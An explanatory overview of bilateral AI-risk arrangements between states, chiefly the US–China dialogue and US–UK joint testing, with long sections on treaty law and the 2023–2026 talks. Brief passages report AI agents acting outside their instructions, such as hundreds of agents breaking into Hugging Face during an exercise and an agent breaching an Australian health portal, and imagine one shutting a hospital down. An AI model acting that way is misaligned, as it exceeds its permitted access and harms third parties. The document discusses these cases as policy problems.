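# Bilateral agreements and dialogues between states on the risks of advanced AI

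## What two-country arrangements on AI are for

A bilateral arrangement on AI is any understanding between two governments about the dangers of advanced AI, whether or not it is legally binding. It may be a series of meetings, a promise in a joint statement, an emergency line, a shared testing programme or a treaty. The United States tests AI models with the United Kingdom, an ally. In September 2026 it agreed with China, a rival, to hold talks about the risks. The two countries also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) uses the American name for the talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) prints the two governments' announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" (President Trump dislikes the term AI)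 where Beijing writes "AI".

### Models, agents, compute and institutes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, answer questions about biology and plan a project. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, in October 2026. Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Developers of "closed" models keep this file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Developers of "open-weight", or openly released, models publish the file, so anyone can download, run and alter the model.

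An AI agent is a system built on such a model that uses tools, like a browser or a command line, to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A person sets the goal and the agent picks the steps.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Governments care about compute because it comes from specialised chips, which a state can count or refuse to sell. The United States, for example, refuses to sell its best chips to China. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's.

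An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced models. The UK has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes it as industry's main contact in the US government for testing and also tasks it with assessing "adversary AI systems". CAISI therefore tests models alongside one foreign government and assesses the models of another.

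### Four dangers

Officials most readily name the danger of a criminal or terrorist group with a capable model. After the leaders' summit of May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) takes this remark as the starting point for the talks. The usual examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the evidence on cyberattacks is better. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, and that its safeguards did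 not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, and the best American models got much further on average (28.5 steps against 17). The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, once somebody directs it and gives it access. On biology, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than American models did. But the test did not check whether the answers were right, so it is weak evidence of how far the model would help someone build a weapon.

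Neither government can deal with this by regulating its own companies. American safeguards don't constrain a Chinese model of similar ability and, as CAISI points out, anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards. China has the same problem with American models. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws, it set up Project Glasswing to help organisations harden their systems. The scheme has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, MacCarthy and Schonander note, and none of the original participants was Chinese. Chinese networks are exposed to the model's capabilities, but the government has no say in who may use it.

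AI agents that act outside their instructions are a newer worry. Before the September summit, Bessent had already listed uncontrolled agents and non-state cyberattacks as subjects for the talks, according to *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), from the Arabic-language outlet Arab48. In one earlier case, during a 2026 safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US-funded broadcaster VOA.

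Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an agent of this sort shutting down a hospital abroad. The country with the hospital would see an intrusion from foreign servers, but from the traffic alone it might not be able to tell whether a government ordered the attack, a criminal directed it or an agent acted outside its instructions. The developer would have the logs and could switch the agent off, but it answers to a different government. However strictly the affected country supervises its own laboratories, it would need that government to respond when contacted.

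Military accidents raise a similar difficulty with higher stakes. An AI-controlled drone may cross a line without orders, and an opponent may assume the crossing was deliberate. Bessent said in November 2026 that the dialogue with China should prevent misunderstandings between the two states, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A state can reduce much of this danger by itself. It can keep people in charge of its own weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that neither leader made his restraint depend on the other's. But a state cannot by itself determine how the other side behaves, or ensure that the other side believes a strange event was an accident.

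The last danger is a race in which each side, afraid of being overtaken, tests less and releases sooner. Officials are reluctant to raise it, and outside experts and some company heads do so instead. Arab48 reports that just before the September summit, Trump opposed new rules that might slow development. If both countries spend three extra months on testing, neither loses ground, but a country that does so alone loses three months. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, expressed this worry from the American side when he put the US lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted by 80,000 Hours.

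The leading country may still be able to slow down alone. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that American companies can slow down by up to the length of their lead without Chinese projects pulling ahead. On that view, a country with a six-month lead could spend two months on safety and still be ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for this, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. Judging by policy, the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". So the leader could slow down in theory, but fear of its rival keeps it from doing so. The country that is behind has no lead to use in this way.

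### How large the gap is

Most recent estimates put Chinese models about half a year behind American ones. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Epoch AI, using data through 2025, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In spring 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. GLM-5.2, from June, roughly matched an American model from the previous December. The gap may be growing again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

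Other sources say the gap has nearly closed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the distance between the two countries' top models has "closed almost completely", and in October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent, according to The Business Times in *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Much of this disagreement is about units. The 3 per cent is the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single test, LiveBench, and when the best models score close together near the top of a test, two points can represent months of work. The choice of test also matters. In July, Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at one kind of web programming, and Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that it had "all but erased" the American lead. A week later, the two institutes found it well behind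 those models on cyberattack.

For diplomacy, the gap in months is the more useful figure because a government can use it to estimate how long it has before an ability that worries it in an American model appears in a Chinese one. The gap is now about six months, so any arrangement that takes three years to negotiate will come several generations of models too late.

### Why begin with two states

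One argument for two-country agreements is speed, since two governments can settle a text without waiting for a hundred others, and no third state can veto it. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, gave a reason for urgency in April 2026 when it warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close: "The timeline is not years, it is months," as quoted by Axios.

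The other argument is that most notable AI models come from two countries. The Stanford index counts 50 from the United States and 30 from China, according to Caixin Global (2026), and Fudan University puts the total for 2025 at 95. An agreement that Washington and Beijing both enforced at home would cover most of the developers whose models are dangerous enough to worry about. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, accepts that some remedies, such as better security at biological laboratories, have to be worldwide, but argues that the two countries must lay the foundation for everybody else. Their deep distrust of each other makes this difficult. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that Chinese officials naturally see an American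 proposal to limit any capability as "a trap".

A two-country arrangement also excludes other countries that AI incidents can harm. According to VOA, Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A communication line between the United States and China would not oblige either government to alert Australia to such an incident. Some excluded countries, including France, also build capable models of their own.

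Governments sign these arrangements but private firms build the models, so a government's promise applies to those firms only through domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the United States or China could warn the other about incidents, it would need a system requiring its own large AI companies to report them. An agreement between two governments may also have to cover many firms. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China.

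Openly released models are probably the biggest gap in these arrangements. Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither government can recall them, and people in any country can use them regardless of what the two governments have agreed. Nearly all of China's models are open, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, and the Trump administration encourages American companies to publish theirs too. They want the two countries to work together on making open models safer, but advise Washington not to press Beijing to restrict them, since Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. This is sensible diplomacy, but it doesn't solve the problem. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months on Epoch AI's general index. Mantell and Stewart report a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity. An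 arrangement that limits a dangerous ability to a few careful organizations therefore delays its spread by only a few months, unless it also covers what developers may publish.

### The kinds of arrangement

A confidence-building measure is a step that lowers the risk of misreading the other side without limiting its weapons, such as advance notice of a military exercise or a rule of conduct for ships that meet at sea. The kinds of arrangement in the table can overlap. An incident channel is a confidence-building measure, and Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that dialogue can serve as one too. Diplomats also sort talks into "tracks". Track 1 is between governments, Track 2 is between private experts, who can try out ideas without committing anyone, and Track 1.5 mixes officials with private experts. Singer convenes Track 2 talks between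 American and Chinese specialists.

The United States and China have no treaty on AI, so the example in the last row comes from nuclear arms control. The confidence-building example comes from Cold War naval relations.

| Kind of arrangement | A real example | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | US–China talks on AI risks, agreed September 2026 | What does the other government fear, and what is it doing about it? |
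| Political commitment | Biden and Xi on human control over nuclear use, November 2024 | What does each side say that it will or will not do? |
| Confidence-building measure | US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | How do we avoid misreading each other? |
| Incident channel | US–China channel for AI incidents, agreed September 2026 | Was that an accident or an attack? |
| Joint testing | UK and US institutes' test of Kimi K3, July 2026 | What can this model do, and do its safeguards hold? |
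| Treaty | US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | What must each side do, and how can the other check? |

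## Dialogue, political commitment and treaty: what each form binds a state to

A promise about AI can be worded almost identically in a summit statement and in a treaty, but its legal effect depends on whether international law governs it. A state that breaks a promise governed by international law has acted unlawfully and owes the other side a remedy. If the promise is only political, the other side can complain, retaliate by lawful means or withdraw, but it has no legal claim.

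### What makes an agreement binding

The main rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980 and has 119 parties, including China. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. American officials still accept many of its rules as customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and applies without a signature.

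Under Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is any written agreement between states that international law governs. The title makes no difference, so a memorandum or an exchange of letters can be a treaty. Americans usually use the word only for agreements made with the Senate's consent, but under international law the "executive agreements" that presidents make without it are also treaties.

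A state must perform its treaties in good faith, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda*. It can't normally escape a treaty by arguing that its president lacked the authority to sign. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows that argument only if the defect was obvious and concerned a domestic rule of fundamental importance. A state may leave a treaty as the text allows or with the other side's consent. If the text has no exit clause and the other side doesn't consent, a state may withdraw only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give twelve months' notice.

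Under Article 60, if one party to a bilateral treaty commits a "material" breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without justification or violates a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty on testing AI models, a late report probably wouldn't qualify, but a government that stopped testing would give the other side good grounds to leave. The injured state may also claim reparations or take countermeasures, which are steps that would normally be unlawful but are allowed as a way to put pressure on a state in breach.

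The International Court of Justice can apply these rules to a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The best-known ruling on accidental treaties came from a disagreement over whether two states had done so. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia met in Doha to discuss a dispute over islands and a sea border, and signed a document headed "Minutes". Seven months later Qatar relied on that document to take the dispute to the Court. Bahrain objected that it was "no more than a simple record of negotiations".

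The International Court of Justice rejected this in *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994). According to its later summary, the Court found that the minutes, like letters the two rulers had exchanged with the Saudi king in 1987, were an international agreement that created rights and obligations. Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never meant to bind his country. The Court replied that he had signed a text recording commitments and could not afterwards call it a mere political understanding. The vote was 15 to 1 (Rosenne, *The World Court*, 2003). Officials who sign the minutes of a meeting on AI therefore risk binding their governments if the minutes list what each government will do.

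Lawyers still disagree about how to tell a treaty from a political promise. The American and British governments look mainly at what the parties intended. Other lawyers look at the subject, wording and context, whatever the signatories later claim to have meant. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) says the two approaches usually give the same answer. But governments have disagreed about whether documents they signed were legally binding. In the 1990s the United States considered certain defence memoranda binding, while Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom did not. The United States considered the 2015 Iran nuclear deal a political commitment, while Iran insisted it was a legal one.

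Careful drafters avoid this by stating that the text creates no legal obligations and by choosing its verbs carefully. The US State Department advises against "shall", "agree" and "undertake" in non-binding texts and recommends "should", "intend to" or "expect to". In the Paris climate agreement, using "should" instead of "shall" in one place kept the national emissions targets from being legally binding. Negotiators often ignore the advice, though. Bradley and his colleagues found "shall" in 45 per cent of the American non-binding agreements they collected, and in 31 per cent of those that expressly disclaimed legal force.

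### From a meeting to a signed text

The table lists the main forms from weakest to strongest. The speeds are approximate because a summit can accelerate almost any process and a hostile legislature can stop it.

| Form | Who can make it | How fast | What a breach costs | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Leaders or officials | Weeks, once leaders want it | Nothing in law; the other side may cancel the next meeting | One side stops coming |
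| Parallel readouts | Each government separately | Hours | An argument about who agreed to what | Either side stops repeating the promise |
| Joint statement | Leaders or ministers together | By the end of the meeting | Embarrassment and lost trust | No set procedure; a new government can drop it |
| Memorandum of understanding (non-binding) | Ministries and agencies | Weeks to months | The partner stops cooperating | Usually by notice |
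| Executive agreement | The US president, within limits | Months | A breach of international law | As its terms allow |
| Ratified treaty | The president with the Senate; in China, the government with the legislature's Standing Committee | A year or more, if at all | A breach of international law | As its terms allow, often after a notice period |

A dialogue commits states only to meeting. Each side can ask about the other's fears and decline to answer questions about its own. This makes talks easy to start, but also easy to use as leverage, because a government loses little by cancelling them.

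A readout is one government's account of a meeting. When two governments publish separate readouts, each chooses its own wording, and there is no shared text to settle differences. In 2015 President Obama and President Xi reached an understanding on cybersecurity, which the White House announced in a "fact sheet" and Beijing in a readout of Xi's visit. Bradley and colleagues noted that, as of 2023, neither government had disclosed the underlying agreement. The September 2026 announcements of AI talks were nearly identical, which leaves less room for dispute, but "super intelligence" and "AI" could turn out to cover different systems.

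A joint statement requires the two sides to agree on one text. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States and China pledged to respect each other's sovereignty and settle disputes peacefully. It had no legal force, but it prepared the way for full diplomatic relations seven years later. Most joint statements matter far less. Bradley and his co-authors collected more than 800 from the White House and the State Department, with contents ranging from shared values to measurable pledges. The verb "will" appears in 84 per cent of them, so firm wording does not show that a statement is legally binding. Very occasionally, one is. The US executive branch, for example, treated a 2012 joint statement with Afghanistan as a legal agreement and reported it to Congress as such.

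Agencies prefer the memorandum of understanding, which often looks like a treaty, with numbered articles and rules for amendment. In the professors' collection, 65 per cent of the non-binding agreements have a clause on termination or withdrawal. More than half of the collection deals with regulatory cooperation, about as many with exchanging information, and a fifth mention inspections. These subjects are close to what two AI institutes would want from each other. The paperwork can be light. An official of the US Federal Trade Commission said that he emails a draft to the State Department, which may reply "change 'shall' to 'intend to'". British departments, by contrast, must send every draft memorandum to the Foreign Office for clearance, as they would a treaty.

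Governments can also combine binding and non-binding forms. A US defence official described signing one binding agreement on stable matters such as liability and property rights, then adding non-binding annexes for particular projects. This could suit AI, because test methods go out of date within months. The treaty would require testing, and technical staff could update the method in an annex without renegotiating the treaty.

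### What an American president can promise

Under the US Constitution, the president can make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present concur (clause quoted in Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020, *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*). If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block it. Presidents now send the Senate few treaties. Bill Clinton sent about 23 a year, Barack Obama about five a year, and Joe Biden a total of three in his first two years. When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the Iran deal was not a treaty, he answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". That was a slight exaggeration, since the Senate had approved New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, five years earlier. New START took about a year to negotiate and another ten months to come into force.

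An executive agreement avoids the two-thirds vote but needs a legal basis. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists three: an earlier treaty, a statute, or the president's own constitutional powers. The State Department relies most on statutes, including some that don't mention international agreements. It cited the president's powers alone for a security agreement with Ukraine. Courts have said little about how far those powers reach, and most scholars think they cover only a narrow range of subjects. An incident line between two governments would be fairly easy to justify under those powers, since it concerns diplomatic communication. A binding promise that American companies will test their models would be much harder to justify without a statute.

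Agreements that touch weapons face a further restriction. Section 2573 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code bars the executive from taking any action under a statute that would "obligate" the United States to limit its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless it uses the treaty power or Congress passes further legislation. Such legislation formally needs only a majority in each house, and Congress used it in 1972 to approve the first US–Soviet limits on missile launchers.

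How this restriction applies to AI is partly guesswork. A ceiling on the number of autonomous drones would fall within it. A rule that companies test a chatbot for biological risks probably would not, because the chatbot is not an armament. Rules on models that find software flaws are a harder case, since a military could use the same models to attack networks. The restriction uses the word "obligate", and a political commitment creates no legal obligation, so a president can argue that the restriction doesn't apply to one. Biden did not need the Senate's approval when he and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

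The US executive branch claims authority to make non-binding agreements on almost any subject, as part of the president's power to conduct diplomacy. Such an agreement has no force in domestic law. A president can promise China that American laboratories will test their models, but can't fine a laboratory for failing to do so unless a law permits it.

For decades presidents could also make these promises without telling Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required them to report executive agreements, but the State Department read it as covering only binding ones. Congress changed this in 2022, and the State Department (2023) issued a rule to carry out the change. The department must now also send Congress the texts of "qualifying" non-binding instruments each month. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably have a significant effect on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior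 minority member of either foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. Under this rule, the department has reported a multilateral understanding on the military use of AI and a memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in Islamabad in June 2026.

A US–China understanding on AI would seem to qualify easily, because the department's criteria include importance to relations with another country and public interest. But the Act exempts non-binding instruments that the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies make under their own authorities, so a promise between two militaries might never reach Congress. The Congressional Research Service also finds it unclear whether officials must write down non-binding oral promises, such as those leaders make at summits. Enforcement is also weak. Under the State Department's regulations, an agreement remains valid even if nobody reports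 it. In June 2026 Congress's auditors told the department to report more promptly and completely, and in August a federal judge allowed the publisher of the legal website Lawfare to proceed with a lawsuit over late and missing texts.

### How China concludes a treaty

Under China's law on treaty procedure, as passed in 1990, the State Council (the cabinet) manages negotiations. China can conclude an agreement in the name of the state, the government or a single ministry. Political treaties need ratification, as do treaties on borders or extradition and any that conflict with existing Chinese law. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the full legislature between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify, and the president carries out the decision. Many other agreements need only the State Council's approval.

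The Standing Committee treats much of this as routine. The state newspaper Global Times (2025) reported that at one session in October 2025 the committee ratified judicial assistance treaties with Zimbabwe and Ethiopia and revised the Cybersecurity Law. It could therefore ratify an AI treaty and amend the rules for Chinese companies in the same week. An American president would need 67 senators to approve the treaty, and usually a separate statute passed by both houses to change the rules for American companies.

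The Communist Party's leadership settles important questions privately before the committee votes. American negotiators can therefore be fairly sure that a treaty Xi wants will pass, while Chinese negotiators can't be as sure about one that an American president wants. This gives the Chinese side some reason to ask why it should make concessions first.

### One promise in four forms

Suppose the two governments want to promise that developers will test whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons before they release it. The drafts below are hypothetical.

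| Form | Draft |
|---|---|
| Parallel readouts | Washington: "The leaders agreed that developers should test AI models for biological risks before release." Beijing: "The two sides exchanged views on the safe development of AI." |
| Joint statement | "The two sides intend to encourage developers to test frontier models for help with biological weapons before release." |
| Memorandum between two AI institutes | "Each institute intends to test its own country's frontier models for help with biological weapons before release, where the developer gives access, and to send the other a summary within 30 days. This memorandum creates no legal obligations. Either institute may end it with 60 days' notice." |
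| Treaty | "Each Party shall prohibit the release of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP until its national authority has tested the model under Annex A and found it below the danger limit set there. Each Party shall notify the other of every test. A Party may withdraw with six months' notice." |

In the case of the readouts, the US government believes it has a promise, but the Chinese government has published none. Both governments can be satisfied with the outcome, and the disagreement will surface only when someone tries to rely on the promise.

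Both governments have approved the same sentence in the joint statement, but a minister could keep the promise it makes just by giving a speech. Nobody has defined "frontier" or decided what a test must include, and the draft does not specify what happens if a model fails.

The memorandum is narrower and more useful. It assigns the work to the people who would do it and gives the other side something to read. It includes the phrase "where the developer gives access" because an agency can't promise what it has no power to deliver. An official of the US Environmental Protection Agency told Bradley and colleagues that her agency prefers non-binding agreements for the same reason, since Congress can cut its funding at any time.

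Only the treaty obliges the governments to control their companies. The draft defines the models it covers by training compute because lawyers need a definition they can apply. A model that crossed the danger limit with less compute would fall outside the rule until the parties amended the threshold. An executive agreement could use the same words, but the US president would need legal authority for it, and no obvious source of authority covers a ban on releases by private companies.

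If a company in one country publishes the weights of an untested model, the other country's government can protest under the joint statement. Under the memorandum, its institute can ask for an explanation and stop sending its own summaries. Under the treaty, that government may have a legal claim, but the release alone doesn't prove a breach. The company's government promised to prohibit such releases, and it has arguably done so if it has a law against them and punishes the company. If it ignored the release, the other government could suspend the treaty.

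Suspension is a weak remedy for breach of a testing agreement. A state that suspends the agreement stops testing its own models, which mostly endangers its own people, whereas suspending a trade agreement hurts the offender through higher tariffs. Suspension also can't recall model weights that have already been published. The threat to suspend would be effective only if the same treaty gave each side something it would miss, such as the other's test results. Upgrading a memorandum to a treaty would not fix this weakness, because it does not depend on legal form.

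### Why governments choose the weaker forms

The classic explanation, given by the political scientist Charles Lipson in 1991, is that governments use informal agreements when they want to act quickly, avoid ratification, keep a promise out of public view or change it as circumstances change. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal added in 2000 that "hard" and "soft" law are the ends of a scale. An agreement is harder if it creates legal obligations, if its terms are precise and if the parties let an outside body interpret it. These features don't always occur together. The memorandum above is fairly precise but creates no legal obligations, while a treaty to "promote safe AI" would be legally binding but so vague that it would require almost nothing of either state.

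Abbott and Snidal argue that hard law is justified when each side has a strong temptation to cheat, and that soft law suits problems governments don't yet understand well, because they can learn before they commit themselves. Both conditions apply to AI. A soft agreement makes sense because no one knows which tests will matter in two years, but a developer can gain time on its rivals by skipping tests, so there is also a case for a hard agreement.

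In practice the United States mostly chooses non-binding forms. Bradley and his co-authors sent freedom-of-information requests to more than 20 federal agencies, sued three of them, and collected more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements in addition to joint statements. Such agreements have become more common since the late 2000s, while executive agreements fell from about 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama. The count exaggerates the growth in non-binding agreements because older records are harder to find. Many recent records are missing too. The Defense Department, for example, had handed over only several hundred of the 6,000 documents it identified as possibly relevant. Nearly all the officials the researchers interviewed said their agencies were using non-binding agreements more. Other countries report the same, and in Mexico 70 per cent of the agreements that reach the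 foreign ministry for review are now non-binding.

States sometimes choose non-binding agreements out of caution towards a particular partner. A US antitrust official said that his division uses non-binding memoranda with countries such as China, India and Russia, where relations are less developed, and may move to a binding agreement once trust has grown. He called the memoranda "trust-building exercises". Rivals sometimes prefer a binding agreement. When President George W. Bush proposed an informal deal on cutting nuclear weapons, President Putin insisted on a legally binding one, partly to ensure that the United States was firmly committed.

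### Are non-binding promises worthless?

Putin's worry is the main argument against political commitments. A government that refuses to bind itself can still leave, and its partner should assume it may. The usual example is the Iran nuclear deal, which Obama made without asking Congress for approval and Trump abandoned on his own authority in 2018. The US government's position is that the withdrawal broke no treaty because the deal was not one. China knows that an American promise on AI in a joint statement would be just as easy to reverse.

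Treaties also lack reliable enforcement. No court can make the United States or China obey one against its will, so compliance with both binding and non-binding agreements depends mostly on self-interest, reputation and what the other side will do in return. When those pressures are strong, non-binding promises can have large effects. In a non-binding 2020 agreement with the Taliban, the United States promised to withdraw from Afghanistan, and President Biden said that missing the final deadline would probably have brought attacks on American troops. Non-binding commitments can also become domestic law. Bank regulators turned the Basel Accords, a set of non-binding international standards, into binding national rules, and the US Congress passed a statute to carry out a non-binding scheme against the trade in conflict diamonds.

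These examples show that non-binding agreements are not always worthless, but they are famous successes and may not be typical. The large collection of agreements doesn't settle the matter either, because it counts promises but doesn't measure whether governments kept them. Governments may well choose the non-binding form for things they would have done anyway.

A more useful test is how much each side would lose if the other stopped cooperating. In many of the agreements that Bradley and his co-authors studied, both sides contribute a little at a time, so if one stops sharing information, the other stops too, and neither has lost much. An exchange of test results between AI institutes would work this way, and a memorandum is probably enough for it. But a side that keeps a promise to delay a valuable model may lose months of its lead before discovering that the other cheated. The sceptics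 are right about joint statements in such cases, but a treaty would do little better unless it also gave each side a way to check that the other was complying.

A binding agreement still has advantages. An exit clause with six months' notice gives the other side time to react. Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, lists signalling among the reasons negotiators choose binding agreements, and an open debate in a legislature is a signal that is hard to fake. If 67 senators voted to hold back American models, Beijing would learn that the promise had support in both parties and might outlast the president who signed it. The Standing Committee can't give Washington the same reassurance, because its votes rarely show disagreement. Washington would have to judge China's commitment by the observable actions of Chinese regulators and companies.

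## The United States–China government dialogue, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have so far dealt with AI through talks and through promises made in separate readouts. Their officials have held two publicly known rounds of talks, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Almost everything else came from meetings between the two presidents.

| Date | Place | Who led on AI | Result |
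|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Woodside, California | Biden and Xi | Agreement that the governments should talk about AI risks |
| May 2024 | Geneva | US National Security Council and State Department; Chinese Foreign Ministry | Separate readouts, no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi | Both affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | Agreement to start a government dialogue |
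| September 2026 | New York | Bessent and He Lifeng | First AI talks inside the trade consultations |
| September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | A dialogue, an incident channel and a November date |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Trump announces "joint guardrails"; Xi calls for more coordination |

### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. They left the details to officials, and the first talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

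The two governments sent different kinds of delegation. According to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American team, which included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, and the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator took part in supporting roles.

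The United States treated the meeting as a specialised discussion of AI risks. In the newsletter's interpretation, China saw it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks had done before. This affects what a meeting can achieve, because an American official who wanted to know how China tests a model for biological risks would have asked a diplomat whose main job was relations with the United States. Officials from the agencies more likely to know the answer also attended, but they didn't lead the delegation.

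At the meeting, the Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, which probably meant surveillance and disinformation. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, including export controls on chips. The two sides also disagreed about who should write global rules. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role, while the United States was wary of words like "rules" and "standards" and preferred to speak of building consensus.

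Afterwards each government published its own readout. The Americans described the talks as "candid and constructive", the Chinese as "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Both wanted to keep talking, but they issued no joint statement and announced no project. Geopolitechs still considers the officials' ability to discuss the subject calmly at a tense time a meaningful step.

The governments later agreed to hold a second round, but it never took place. The Geneva talks had left no working group or unfinished draft, so nobody had a task that required another meeting. Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in Lima that November, but it was their last meeting, and Biden left office two months later. The Trump administration was lukewarm about reviving the Geneva talks and had little to lose by letting them lapse, because they had produced nothing it valued. The two countries'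 dealings on AI turned instead to chip exports and computing power.

### Beijing, May 2026: the "protocol"

The gap lasted two years, until Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet made a formal announcement, so the American account came from television interviews, which Geopolitechs transcribed.

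Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing". Moments later he said he wanted some anyway. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

Bessent almost certainly used "protocol" to mean an agreed procedure, though lawyers often use the word for a treaty that supplements another treaty. In the same interview he stressed that everything American AI companies had done with their own government was voluntary. On that basis, Washington could tell Beijing what American companies usually do, but it couldn't promise that they would continue. Four months later the two governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel without using the word "protocol".

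### New York, September 2026: AI joins the trade talks

By September the officials who run the trade relationship had taken over discussions of AI. Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier responsible for trade with the United States, met in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. According to an Axios report cited by the Chinese news site Guancha in *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能"共同风险"* (2026), a senior American official said it made sense for Bessent to lead because he and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, were already the main officials on China. Bessent also had standing with the AI industry. He had joined Trump in June when the president discussed AI standards with the heads of leading companies, and had helped calm a dispute between Anthropic and the White House.

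Bessent expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models, which was sensible given how many Chinese models are open. But Bessent and He had only a few hours, and they also had to discuss trade, rare earths and other economic questions. Lower-ranking officials could continue until the Monday. Neither government wanted to discuss slowing AI development. The Trump administration had rejected appeals from American AI executives to do so, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry had warned that same week against "spreading panic".

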